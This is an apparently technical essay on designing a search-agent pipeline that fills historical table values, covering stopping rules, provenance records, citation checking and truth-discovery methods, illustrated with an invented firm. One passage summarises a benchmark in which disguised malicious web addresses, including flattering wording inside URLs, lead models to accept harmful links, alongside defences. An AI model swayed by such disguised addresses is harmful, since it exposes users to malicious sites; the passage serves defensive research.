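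Small agents make both errors on similar kinds of questions. In *HALT* (2026), an agent with 7 billion parameters stopped before it had all the evidence it needed on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) found that 27.3% of Search-R1's searches came after it could already have answered correctly. On 10 of 200 questions, the extra searching turned a right answer into a wrong one. Telling an agent to search more, or less, would fix one error but make the other worse.

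A high number of searches also doesn't indicate a good answer. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 long research tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, 68.8 out of 100, with the fewest searches, about 9.5 per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the most, about 22 times per task, and scored 53.9. Stronger models probably need fewer searches, so these results don't show that cutting an agent's searches would improve it.

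Searching makes models less likely to decline a question, which is the more worrying effect for a pipeline. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on matched answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, the share of answerable questions they got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable ones they declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they declined only 22% of those. "Where is Halden's headquarters?" also lacks context if it doesn't include a date.

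### A stopping rule

These results suggest that the agent should decide when to stop based on what the pages contain, with a limit on the number of searches in case they never contain enough. It should search again if the pages disagree about the value, if only one origin supports it, or if no page states what was true on the as-of date. Origins count separately only if they didn't get the claim from each other or from a common source.

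The rule can be written compactly. Let $t$ be the as-of date and $S_v$ the set of independent origins stating that value $v$ was correct at $t$. The scaffold accepts $v$ when

$$|S_v| \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad S_w = \varnothing \text{ for every other value } w$$

If no value passes, the agent searches again. If none has passed after its budget of $B$ searches, it abstains. For fields with several correct values, such as a book's authors, the second condition would have to change.

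Halden's contact page and the directory entry count for neither city, because they list York without a start date. Both sets are therefore empty after the first search, and the run that earlier ended with York would continue. Suppose the relocation query finds a 2024 newspaper story reporting that the firm is leaving Leeds after twenty years, which gives Leeds one origin for the end of 2022. The register query then finds a filing that moved the registered office from Leeds to York in 2024, and the owner has confirmed that this firm's registered office is its headquarters. Leeds now has two origins and York has none, so the scaffold accepts Leeds after three searches. Without the filing, the agent would continue to its search limit and then leave the cell unchanged.

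How many searches to allow per conflict is a matter of judgement, but six seems a reasonable place to start. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, accuracy rose from 18.5% with no searches to 34%, 43%, 46% and 47% with one to four, so the fourth search added very little. Xie and colleagues found that the accuracy of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, levelled off at about seven searches. An owner can raise or lower the limit after checking how often the last search or two changed the outcome on known cases.

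The scaffold's code should enforce the stopping rule, and the model should only record the value, period and origin that each page gives. When Zhang and colleagues wrote a stopping rule into the prompt, the agents followed it only partly or not at all. Smaller models that were told their budget mostly waited for the last permitted step. When the scaffold enforced the rule by allowing only a final answer after five useless results in a row, every model succeeded more often when the search tool had failed.

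A pipeline should copy the enforcement but not the forced answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was made to answer at that point, it got 114 of 284 questions right. This raised its score because the test counted unanswered questions as wrong, but in a table it would mean 170 wrong values. The pipeline's version is also harder for the model, since spotting a paragraph on an unrelated topic is much easier than noticing that a contact page doesn't cover 2022.

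Before the limit, a failed query should lead to a different kind of query, but past failures can make agents less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of either ten fruitless steps or ten neutral steps of the same length. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to change direction after the fruitless history. For most, the difference was modest, but Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of runs after the fruitless history and 87% after the neutral one. Describing the failed work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. A scaffold could start the next query in a fresh session containing only the question, although the experiment didn't test that fix.

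Under this rule, one page that wrongly puts Halden in York in 2022 is enough to block Leeds, however many good sources support it, and a person then has to review the case. That is manageable for a few conflicts a week, but with thousands a night, the owner will need a way to weigh the sources against each other.

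## Checking where a claim comes from

The stopping rule accepted Leeds because a newspaper story and a register filing both placed Halden there at the end of 2022. That result holds only if the filing came from the register, the newspaper had its own source, and both pages contained what the model recorded. The scaffold can check each of these points and should keep the results separate, because a page can do well on one check and badly on another.

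| Question | Check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the page? | Code compares the site's registered domain with a list of known publishers | Someone has hacked a known publisher's site |
| Can the publisher know this fact? | The owner lists suitable publishers for each column | A well-placed publisher leaves an old page online |
| Where did the page get the claim? | The agent follows the page's links and searches for its distinctive wording | The page copied its text without credit, or machine-written pages cite one another |
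| Does the page support the claim? | Code finds the quoted passage in a stored copy, and a second model judges it | The agent read only a snippet, or the page changed before anyone stored it |

### The publisher and what it can know

Ordinary code can identify a publisher more reliably than a language model can. Every web address contains a registered domain, such as a company's name followed by ".com". Whoever holds the domain can add almost any words before and after it. For example, the address "companyregister.gov.unknown-site.example" belongs to the holder of unknown-site.example, not to a government.

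Models often accept malicious web addresses that have been disguised. To build *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the domains of real malicious sites from public blocklists and disguised them by changing only the words around them. This gave 61,845 addresses in ten everyday settings, such as parcel tracking and weather. The prompt recommended the link, for instance as an official tracking page, but also warned about possible attacks. The twelve models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses. Flattering phrases in the address, such as "this is a popular food delivery service", worked 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for imitations of well-known domains.

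Most of these models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are old. The researchers also rewrote disguises that rarely worked, judged success by what the model wrote about the link, and sent a real agent to only three of the sites. The figures therefore don't show how often a current search agent would open such a page, which would first have to appear in its search results.

As a defence, Kong and colleagues trained a small filter model on 280 labelled addresses. It lowered one vulnerable model's acceptance rate by an average of 81 percentage points in nine other settings, but by only 30 points for weather. A simpler option is for the pipeline's code to extract the registered domain, which none of these disguises changes, and look it up in the owner's list. This lookup can't detect a hacked page on a genuine site or forged signs of authority in a page's text.

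Even an identified publisher may not be in a position to know the fact. A company register has Halden's registered office because firms have to report changes, but it may not record where the directors work. A local newspaper probably gives the right location for a large employer's head office but may be vague about dates. Listing suitable publishers for each column therefore makes more sense than rating websites as good or bad in general.

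An old page can mislead an agent even when it comes from the publisher best placed to know the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's own site, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article from the site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

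A scoring formula can hide a problem with dates. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) ranked evidence for changes to a dataset with the score

$$ES = 0.30A + 0.25R + 0.20S + 0.15C + 0.10T$$

where $A$ is the source's authority, $R$ its relevance, $S$ how specific it is, $C$ its consistency with other evidence and $T$ whether it applies to the right time. The experiment fixed $C$ at 0.7 for every source. Suppose Halden's contact page gets full marks for authority, relevance and specificity, and zero for time. It still scores 0.855, while a page that also covers 2022 scores 0.955. Fadlallah presents the weights as a working heuristic and expects other fields to choose their own. For a table about the past, though, no weight on $T$ is as safe as the stopping rule, which leaves the contact page out altogether. Fadlallah's rule that blogs, forums and unverified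 pages can't justify a high-impact change alone is easier to adopt as it stands.

### Where the page got the claim

Halden's directory entry may have copied the contact page, in which case the two pages have one origin. To find out, the agent can follow the links and credits on each page until it reaches whoever first recorded the fact. It can also search for an unusual phrase from the page to see where else it appears. The newspaper story needs the same check. If the reporter took the Leeds address from the register, the story and the filing share an origin, and the agent shouldn't have accepted Leeds yet under the stopping rule. If the reporter interviewed the landlord of the Leeds building, the story counts as a separate source.

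Copying is hard to trace when software does it on a large scale. In October 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia with more than 885,000 articles. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI was generating it with material from Wikipedia, which many Grokipedia articles cite. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* later reported that Grokipedia content was appearing in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. If someone pastes such an answer into a blog post, an agent could find the same claim on Wikipedia, Grokipedia and the blog, and mistake the copies for three independent reports.

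Errors can enter when one source copies another. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia but added that her father had died in May 2021. For this, the entry cited a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, which doesn't mention his death. Code could have flagged this citation from the dates alone, since a 2017 article can't report a 2021 death unless someone has edited it since.

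Machine-written sources are common enough to matter. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 audit of AI search engines, classified about 16% of the cited pages it could download as probably AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Detection software makes mistakes, machine-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't measure how many of these pages cite one another. Still, if the agent follows a claim from page to page without reaching a person, a document or a measurement, the scaffold should count zero origins for it.

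### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Most citations from current models lead to real pages on the right topic, which makes them look more reliable than they are. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then fetched the pages they cited. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The test may be somewhat harsh, because the software applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence could fail against a page the model had cited only for a later one.

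The share of cited claims that the pages supported also fell as the agents searched more. For GPT-5.4, it was 79% with a limit of two tool calls, 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The test covered only two models, and writing a long report is harder than filling one cell. Still, the result gives an owner another reason to keep searches for single facts short.

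Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, often cite pages that don't support their statements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages contained that advice. The overviews' accuracy was unrelated to how well their sources supported them, so even a correct answer may cite pages that don't support it.

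Agents sometimes had a supporting page but cited a different one. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran the companies' models on a fixed set of prompts. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer never cited. A scaffold that stores only the cited page could therefore discard the page that the value came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises research by van Dort and Heuss that offers a partial explanation. Inside one retrieval-augmented model, they could separate the decision to attach a citation from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

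Citation errors seem much rarer when the question asks for a single fact. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that had changed after its training data ended. With live search, the cited page contradicted 2.6% of the graded answers. Looking up single facts is closer to what a pipeline does, but this measure is more lenient because it doesn't count pages that merely fail to mention the fact. If the agent answered Leeds and cited a page with nothing about Halden's location in 2022, that would not be counted as an error.

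Many of the remaining errors come from relying on search snippets. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it used live search. In a controlled test with seven model configurations, answers that relied only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might explain part of that gap, so the researchers also put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into the prompt. When Google's gemma-4-31b had to open the page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, and it hadn't opened any page in those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still made 8 errors in 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so having the right page doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

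The scaffold can prevent citations to unread pages. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how agents choose citations, the prompt barred the model from citing a snippet unless it had also received the page's content. Code can enforce this by rejecting any citation to a page not logged as opened. The model should then copy the exact passage that supports its value, and code should check that the passage appears in the downloaded page. This also catches most invented sources. Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of cited URLs were invented, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports 3% to 13%.

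Finding the passage doesn't prove that it supports the claim, so a second model should judge that. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, has useful rules for such a judge, which must read the full text, identify the strongest passage and infer nothing from the title or outside knowledge. For Halden, the claim has to include the date. Given the contact page, the judge would accept "Halden's headquarters is in York" but should reject "Halden's headquarters was in York on 31 December 2022".

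Results from Walters and colleagues suggest that this check would catch many outdated answers. When they asked the model for a source, the page it cited contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 up-to-date ones. The check would miss the other six outdated answers.

Cited pages may also disappear or have their content replaced, as Onweller and colleagues point out. If Halden edits its contact page next month, nobody will be able to tell whether the model misread the old version. So the scaffold should save a copy when the agent opens the page, and run its checks on that copy. It should also save the page's final address. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini gives some links through a redirect service, and that some of those redirects had expired.

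### How models judge sources

An owner might hope to leave some of these judgements to the model. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose when sources disagree. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, organisations and other things, each pair differing in one detail, such as the location of a headquarters. Thirteen open models had to choose between the two values, first without sources and then with one table attributed to, say, an invented government agency and the other to an invented social media user. The preference for the source of value $A$ is

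$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

If the probability of $A$ rises from 50% to 60% when the sources appear, the preference is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a habit of choosing the first table wouldn't count as a preference.

The models mostly preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but it doesn't account for whether the publisher is in a position to know the particular fact. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although the tables contained no good basis for deciding.

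Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, under the same username, all the models came to prefer it to the government's table, with an average shift of about 30 points. Two tables from two different users had a similar effect, about 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models apparently reacted much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

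Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. For a small Gemma model, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The single-table result suggests a simpler fix, in which the scaffold merges identical passages and lists their publishers together before passing them to the model. This will miss some cases, because websites often reword what they copy. The study also had models answer without reasoning first, and its newest models date from 2025, so current models may be less easily swayed.

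Explicit warnings about a source may influence a model less than the source's date. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were given a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite answers, and were asked whether a risk, such as that of a machine failing, would be high or low a minute later. Each setting had 2,000 cases. In one setting, the correct source covered a more recent period. In another, both sources covered the same period, but half of the wrong source's numbers were missing or a note said that its data was partly corrupted.

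The models followed recency more consistently than reliability, and most lost more accuracy in the reliability setting. The more recent source was always correct in the recency test, so the study doesn't measure how often models would follow a newer source that was wrong. That case matters more for a table about 2022. The models' weak response to reliability notes is also a reason to have code remove a page that fails a check instead of leaving it in the prompt with a warning.

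The largest errors came when a forecasting tool contradicted the observations it had supposedly analysed. The Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero when the tool's forecast came after the observations. Llama and Mistral models were less affected. The effect may not carry over to search results, which are a different kind of tool output. An owner can test for it by giving the model a false search result that contradicts a reliable record. Evidence also generally had more influence when it came later in the prompt. Running the same case with the pages in reverse order would show whether the answer depends on their position.

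Amani and colleagues found that the pages agents cited tended to come from more popular sites than the search results as a whole. The researchers treat popularity as a sign of authority, but the people who write for a popular site may know nothing about a small firm like Halden. The sources an agent sees also depend on its search service. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but they were absent from Claude's.

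### A provenance record for one value

The pipeline should keep the information from all these checks with the value. Fadlallah's framework logs the source, tool output, rule and affected records for every cleaning decision, and preserves the original value. A value found through live search needs a more detailed record, because the owner can't count on finding the same pages again.

Part of the record describes the decision. For Halden it could look like this:

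| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Halden Instruments had its headquarters in Leeds on 31 December 2022 |
| Rival values | York, from one database, the contact page and a directory entry, none with a start date |
| Rule applied | Two independent origins for one city on the as-of date and none for any other; the registered office counts as the headquarters for this firm |
| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol, with version 3.2 of the scaffold |

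The rest describes each page that supports the value. The details are invented, like the company.

| Field | Register filing | Newspaper story |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | "Registered office: Leeds, 12 March 2004 to 3 June 2024" | "Halden will leave its Leeds head office in June after twenty years" |
| Address | Final address of the filing on the register's site | Final address of the story on the newspaper's site |
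| Publisher | The company register | A Leeds newspaper |
| Publication date | 5 June 2024 | 9 April 2024 |
| Origin of the claim | Halden's own notices to the register | Interview with the landlord of the Leeds building |
| Time of reading | 4 December 2026, 02:14:31 UTC | 4 December 2026, 02:14:09 UTC |
| Stored copy | File 48212 and its checksum | File 48211 and its checksum |
| Query | Halden Instruments company register, change of registered office | Halden Instruments relocation |

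The passages matter most for Halden because they give the period when Leeds was correct. The publication dates, both in 2024, would be misleading alone. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a later reader can recalculate it to see whether anyone has altered the copy. A reviewer can use the rival values to reopen the decision without repeating the search. If the owner later learns that Halden's directors had already moved to York in 2021, the record also shows that the rule wrongly treated the registered office as the headquarters.

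In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a general model for such records. PROV describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In Halden's record, the entities include the value, the passages and the stored copies. The activities are the searches, the readings and the decision that produced the value. In PROV, an "agent" is anything that bears some responsibility, a broader meaning than the word has in this field, so the newspaper, the language model and the pipeline's owner are all agents.

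PROV also defines links between these items. A derivation link connects Leeds to the two passages, and a quotation link connects each passage to the stored copy it came from. PROV has a separate link for a primary source, which suits the landlord's interview. The stopping rule fits what PROV calls a plan, the steps an agent intended to follow. PROV has no category for rival values, but the pipeline can list them as entities that the decision used. A PROV record doesn't show whether any of these sources is right. But a program can follow its links, unlike a paragraph of explanation, so if the newspaper later retracts its story, the owner can find every value in the table that depended on it.

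## Weighing sources that disagree

A pipeline has to give more weight to better sources, or one bad page can block any amount of good evidence. Its owner therefore needs a way to measure how good each source is.

Truth discovery methods estimate the accuracy of sources and the true values together, using only the conflicting data. Researchers developed them for tables in which many sources cover the same items. A language model can also weigh the sources by reading either the listed values or the pages themselves.

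### Estimating accuracy and truth together

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, was an early method of this kind. It assumes that accurate sources give mostly true values, and that a value is probably true if accurate sources give it. Because each judgment depends on the other, a program can start with a guess at every source's accuracy, use the guesses to estimate which values are true, use those values to correct the accuracy estimates, and repeat.

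TruthFinder judged a value only by the sources that gave it and ignored those that gave something else, which tended to make it overconfident. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, counted the evidence on both sides and added a check for copying. Their loop works like this:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each pair of sources, calculate the probability that one copied from the other.
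3. For each value, add up the weights of the sources that gave it, with less weight for likely copiers.
4. Convert these totals into probabilities, and set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gave.
5. Return to step 2 with the new accuracies. When they stop changing, choose the value with the highest total for each item.

A source with accuracy $A$ gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

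where $n$ is the number of false values it could have given. If a value is true, the source gives it with probability $A$. If the value is false, the source gives it with probability $(1-A)/n$, because the formula spreads mistakes evenly over the false values. Dividing the first probability by the second gives $nA/(1-A)$, and taking the logarithm lets the program add weights instead of multiplying ratios. If $C(v)$ is the total weight behind value $v$, the probability that $v$ is true is

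$$P(v)=\frac{e^{C(v)}}{\sum_{w} e^{C(w)}}$$

The sum covers all $n+1$ possible values, and a value that no source gives has a total of zero.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the loop with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Source 1 is right every time. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and changed a few entries.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
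|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

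A majority vote gives the wrong affiliations for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. After one round of the loop, source 1 has an estimated accuracy of 0.52, about the same as sources 3, 4 and 5. But the program has reduced the combined weight of those three because they share unusual values, which increases source 1's relative weight. By the fourth round all five affiliations are right. When the loop ends after eleven rounds, the estimated accuracy is 0.97 for source 1 and 0.40 for source 3. Without the check for copying, sources 3 and 4 would have looked the most accurate and received more weight, which would have reinforced their errors.

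### Leeds or York

Suppose a company register with an accuracy of 0.95 gives Leeds as Halden's headquarters at the end of 2022, and three blogs with an accuracy of 0.6 each give York. If those are the only two possible cities, $n$ is 1. The copying check in the 2009 paper assumes more than one false value, but the weight formula also works with one. The register contributes a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favour of Leeds. Each blog contributes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of York, so the three together contribute $1.5^3$, or 3.375. The odds for Leeds are therefore 19/3.375, about 5.6 to 1, or a probability of 85%, whereas a majority vote would have chosen York.

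The result depends heavily on whether the blogs are independent.

| Sources for York | Their combined ratio | Probability of Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent blogs | 3.375 | 85% |
| Eight independent blogs | 25.6 | 43% |
| Eight blogs that all copied one page | 1.5 | 93% |

Often the owner suspects copying but can't be sure. The 2009 method then multiplies a source's weight by $1-cp$ once for each source already counted, where $p$ is the probability that the two are dependent and $c$ is the share of its values that a copier copies. With $p$ at 0.4 and $c$ at 0.8, the second blog counts as 0.68 of a source and the third as 0.46. Together, the eight blogs count as about three sources, which brings Leeds back to 85%.

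The number of possible false values matters even more. England has many cities, so an owner might set $n$ to 10. The probability of Leeds against three independent blogs then drops from 85% to 5%. This is sound if errors are random, because three sources that each chose a wrong city at random would seldom agree. But a blogger who is wrong about Halden in 2022 will nearly always name York, where the firm is now. Dong and colleagues recognise that outdated values turn up more often than other false values and offer a version of the formula that allows for this. For a fact that changes over time, setting $n$ to 1 is a simple and cautious alternative.

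The accuracies are also uncertain. If someone checked 20 of the register's rows and found 19 correct, the natural estimate of its accuracy is 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The probability that Leeds is correct, despite three independent blogs that disagree, would be 63% if the register's accuracy were 85% and 97% if it were 99%.

### Assumptions about sources and dates

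The formula assumes that each item has one true value and that an independent source is more likely to give that value than any particular false one. It also assumes that a source is equally accurate on every item and that its errors on different items are unrelated. A register that is excellent for addresses but poor for staff numbers violates the equal-accuracy assumption, which is a good reason to estimate accuracy separately for each column.

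Most importantly for Halden, the method assumes that the facts don't change. Dong and colleagues had in mind facts such as who wrote a book or what a company's revenue was in a past year. Suppose two business directories list where firms are today, a register lists where they were in 2022, and each is 95% accurate. Both directories list Halden in York, and the register lists it in Leeds. The formula gives York a probability of 95%, although all three sources may be correct about the date they describe. The loop can make this worse, because the directories agree with each other about every firm that has moved, so their estimated accuracy rises while the register's falls. A majority of accurate sources can't correct a mistake about the date, so the pipeline has to remove values for other dates before it calculates any weights.

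Copying is the other large source of error. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, both of which spread across several outlets. The check for copying depends mainly on shared mistakes, because even a few are strong evidence that one source copied the other. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for book data, two sources would give the same false value for 0.04% of items if they were independent and for 16% if one had copied. The rates at which both would give the true value are much closer, at 64% and 77%.

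The researchers tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting sources by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, and checking for copying alone raised it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%, or 89% when similar author lists also counted as partial support for each other. In simulated data where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than majority vote. A pipeline owner who doesn't check for copying may therefore do better with majority vote than with accuracy weights. People can also fake agreement on purpose. In one simulation with 25 ordinary sources, four coordinated sources with accurate data elsewhere could change a single value.

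Detecting copies this way takes a lot of overlapping data. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Halden's three databases probably share thousands of firms, so the method suits them well. But when an agent finds a few web pages for one cell, the pages share almost no other data to compare, so the agent has to trace where each page got its claim.

The estimated accuracies can also be far too high. A version of TruthFinder estimated the average accuracy of 46 bookstores at 91%, but their accuracy measured against the book covers was 54%. The 2009 method's estimate was closer, at about 61%. An owner who wants to accept values with an estimated probability above 95% should first check how often such values are right.

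### Choosing values with a language model

*Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (June 2026) had models choose among listed values for books and films as well as for the flight data. It compared the models with majority vote and three other conventional methods, which estimate how reliable the sources are. Each prompt covered one book, film or flight, so the model could compare the values but couldn't learn from other rows which sources were usually right. The table shows F1 scores.

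| Data | Best conventional method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Film directors | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flight times and gates | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

GPT-4o-mini beat the conventional methods on all three datasets, but the researchers had chosen the best of many prompts for it and then reused those prompts with the other two models. GPT-4o, a larger model, lost to the best conventional method on films and, narrowly, on flights. None of the conventional methods checked for copying, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would do against the full 2009 loop.

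Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.452 on book authors with a prompt that used generic terms such as "entity" and "source" and included one example. It scored 0.782 when the prompt instead referred to books, authors and sellers. Telling the model to choose only from the listed values didn't help on books or films. On flights, it got almost every scheduled time right but scored 0.835 on actual departure times, where many errors were off by a few minutes. A model can recognise that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" are the same author, but this kind of knowledge doesn't help it choose between 9:41 and 9:44.

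The format of the evidence can matter too. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave models both ordinary text and facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short linked statements. Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 86.0 out of 100 when the evidence was sound, 76.2 when the text contained the conflicting evidence, and 21.9 when the knowledge graph did. This result comes from one small model, but pipelines often put database rows and web pages in the same prompt, so an owner could test for the same weakness by swapping the values between the two formats.

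### Votes among several agents

Another common idea is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. This has the same copying problem, because agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested the idea with 13 agents built on five small open models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, mostly without looking anything up. Six used Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of 160 questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. Four used Qwen2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%.

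Majority vote was right 62.4% of the time. Most of the classical methods did worse, including TruthFinder at 52.5% and the 2009 method at 53.0%. They treated agreement among the six Llama agents as a sign of accuracy and gave those agents even more influence. The 2009 method's check for copying didn't prevent this because it looks for shared mistakes, and it doesn't identify a dominant group's answers as mistakes.

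Berti-Equille proposed dividing each agent's weight by the number of agents that share its base model, so the six Llama agents together count as about one vote. These weights can be calculated without knowing which answers are right. Accuracy rose to 71.6%. A single weighted vote did as well as the full loop, so the gain came from the weights. On 10,000 questions the improvement was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

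The weights can also reduce accuracy. On MMLU, they beat majority vote in 98% of random selections of agents when the largest group of agents was less accurate than the others, but lost to it in 84% when the largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two cases apart without known answers. With 20 labelled questions, simply choosing the agent that did best on them was more accurate than any of the voting methods, scoring 80.5% on the smaller MMLU set, compared with 71.1% for the label-free weights.

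These were small models working mainly from memory, and larger ones may make less similar errors. Still, an owner who runs the same search agent five times and gets York each time shouldn't count the runs as five sources, because the runs share a model and probably read the same three pages. The owner would do better to look up the right answers to some past conflicts and use them to choose one good agent.

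### Reading conflicting pages

So far, the values were already in a table or a list of options. Weighing web pages is harder because the agent first has to work out what each page claims. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,814 real questions, with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs openly contradicted each other. The benchmark tests whether a model can group the paragraphs by answer, cover all the answers and give the reasons for each. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short, although both are now old. These tasks are quite relevant to a pipeline, because code can't weigh the sources for Leeds and York until something has sorted the pages into those two groups.

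*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Each question has one short, verifiable answer and took over an hour to prepare. The table shows how often four models correctly answered the 254 questions in the larger set.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
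| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

The three OpenAI models used ChatGPT's own search, whereas the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. Those results slightly raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on facts that change within a year, from 6.2% to 7.8%, but lowered it from 32.9% to 15.2% on facts that never change, so the pages often replaced correct knowledge with errors.

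The hardest 111 questions form a separate set, Seal-0. The researchers included a question only if several models failed it in all of their 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 got 43.2% of these right. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ranks first with 57.4% on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard, which covers only six models. Stronger models have come out since, and the questions have been public since 2025, so a high score today could partly come from memorized answers.

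More reasoning didn't reliably help on Seal-0. OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% with low reasoning effort, 17.1% with medium and 14.4% with high, though the differences amount to only a few questions. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning can build on misleading material from the pages. These results give an owner little reason to expect that a higher effort setting will resolve a conflict.

Weighing the sources was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 just the document with the answer, it still got only 48.0% right, so it often failed to work out the answer from good evidence. Five researchers who hadn't written the questions also struggled, averaging 38.8% on a sample of 50 with unlimited use of Google, and 50.4% when given five pages, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. A person asked to settle a hard conflict may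 therefore also get it wrong, especially with only a few minutes to do it.

### Answers that miss a conflict

A benchmark that scores only final answers can't show whether an agent noticed that its sources disagreed. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, score this directly. Their October 2026 benchmark puts an answer and all its retrieved pages through a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

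1. The main claim cites a real page on the topic.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages have independent origins.
4. If any retrieved pages disagree, the answer acknowledges it.
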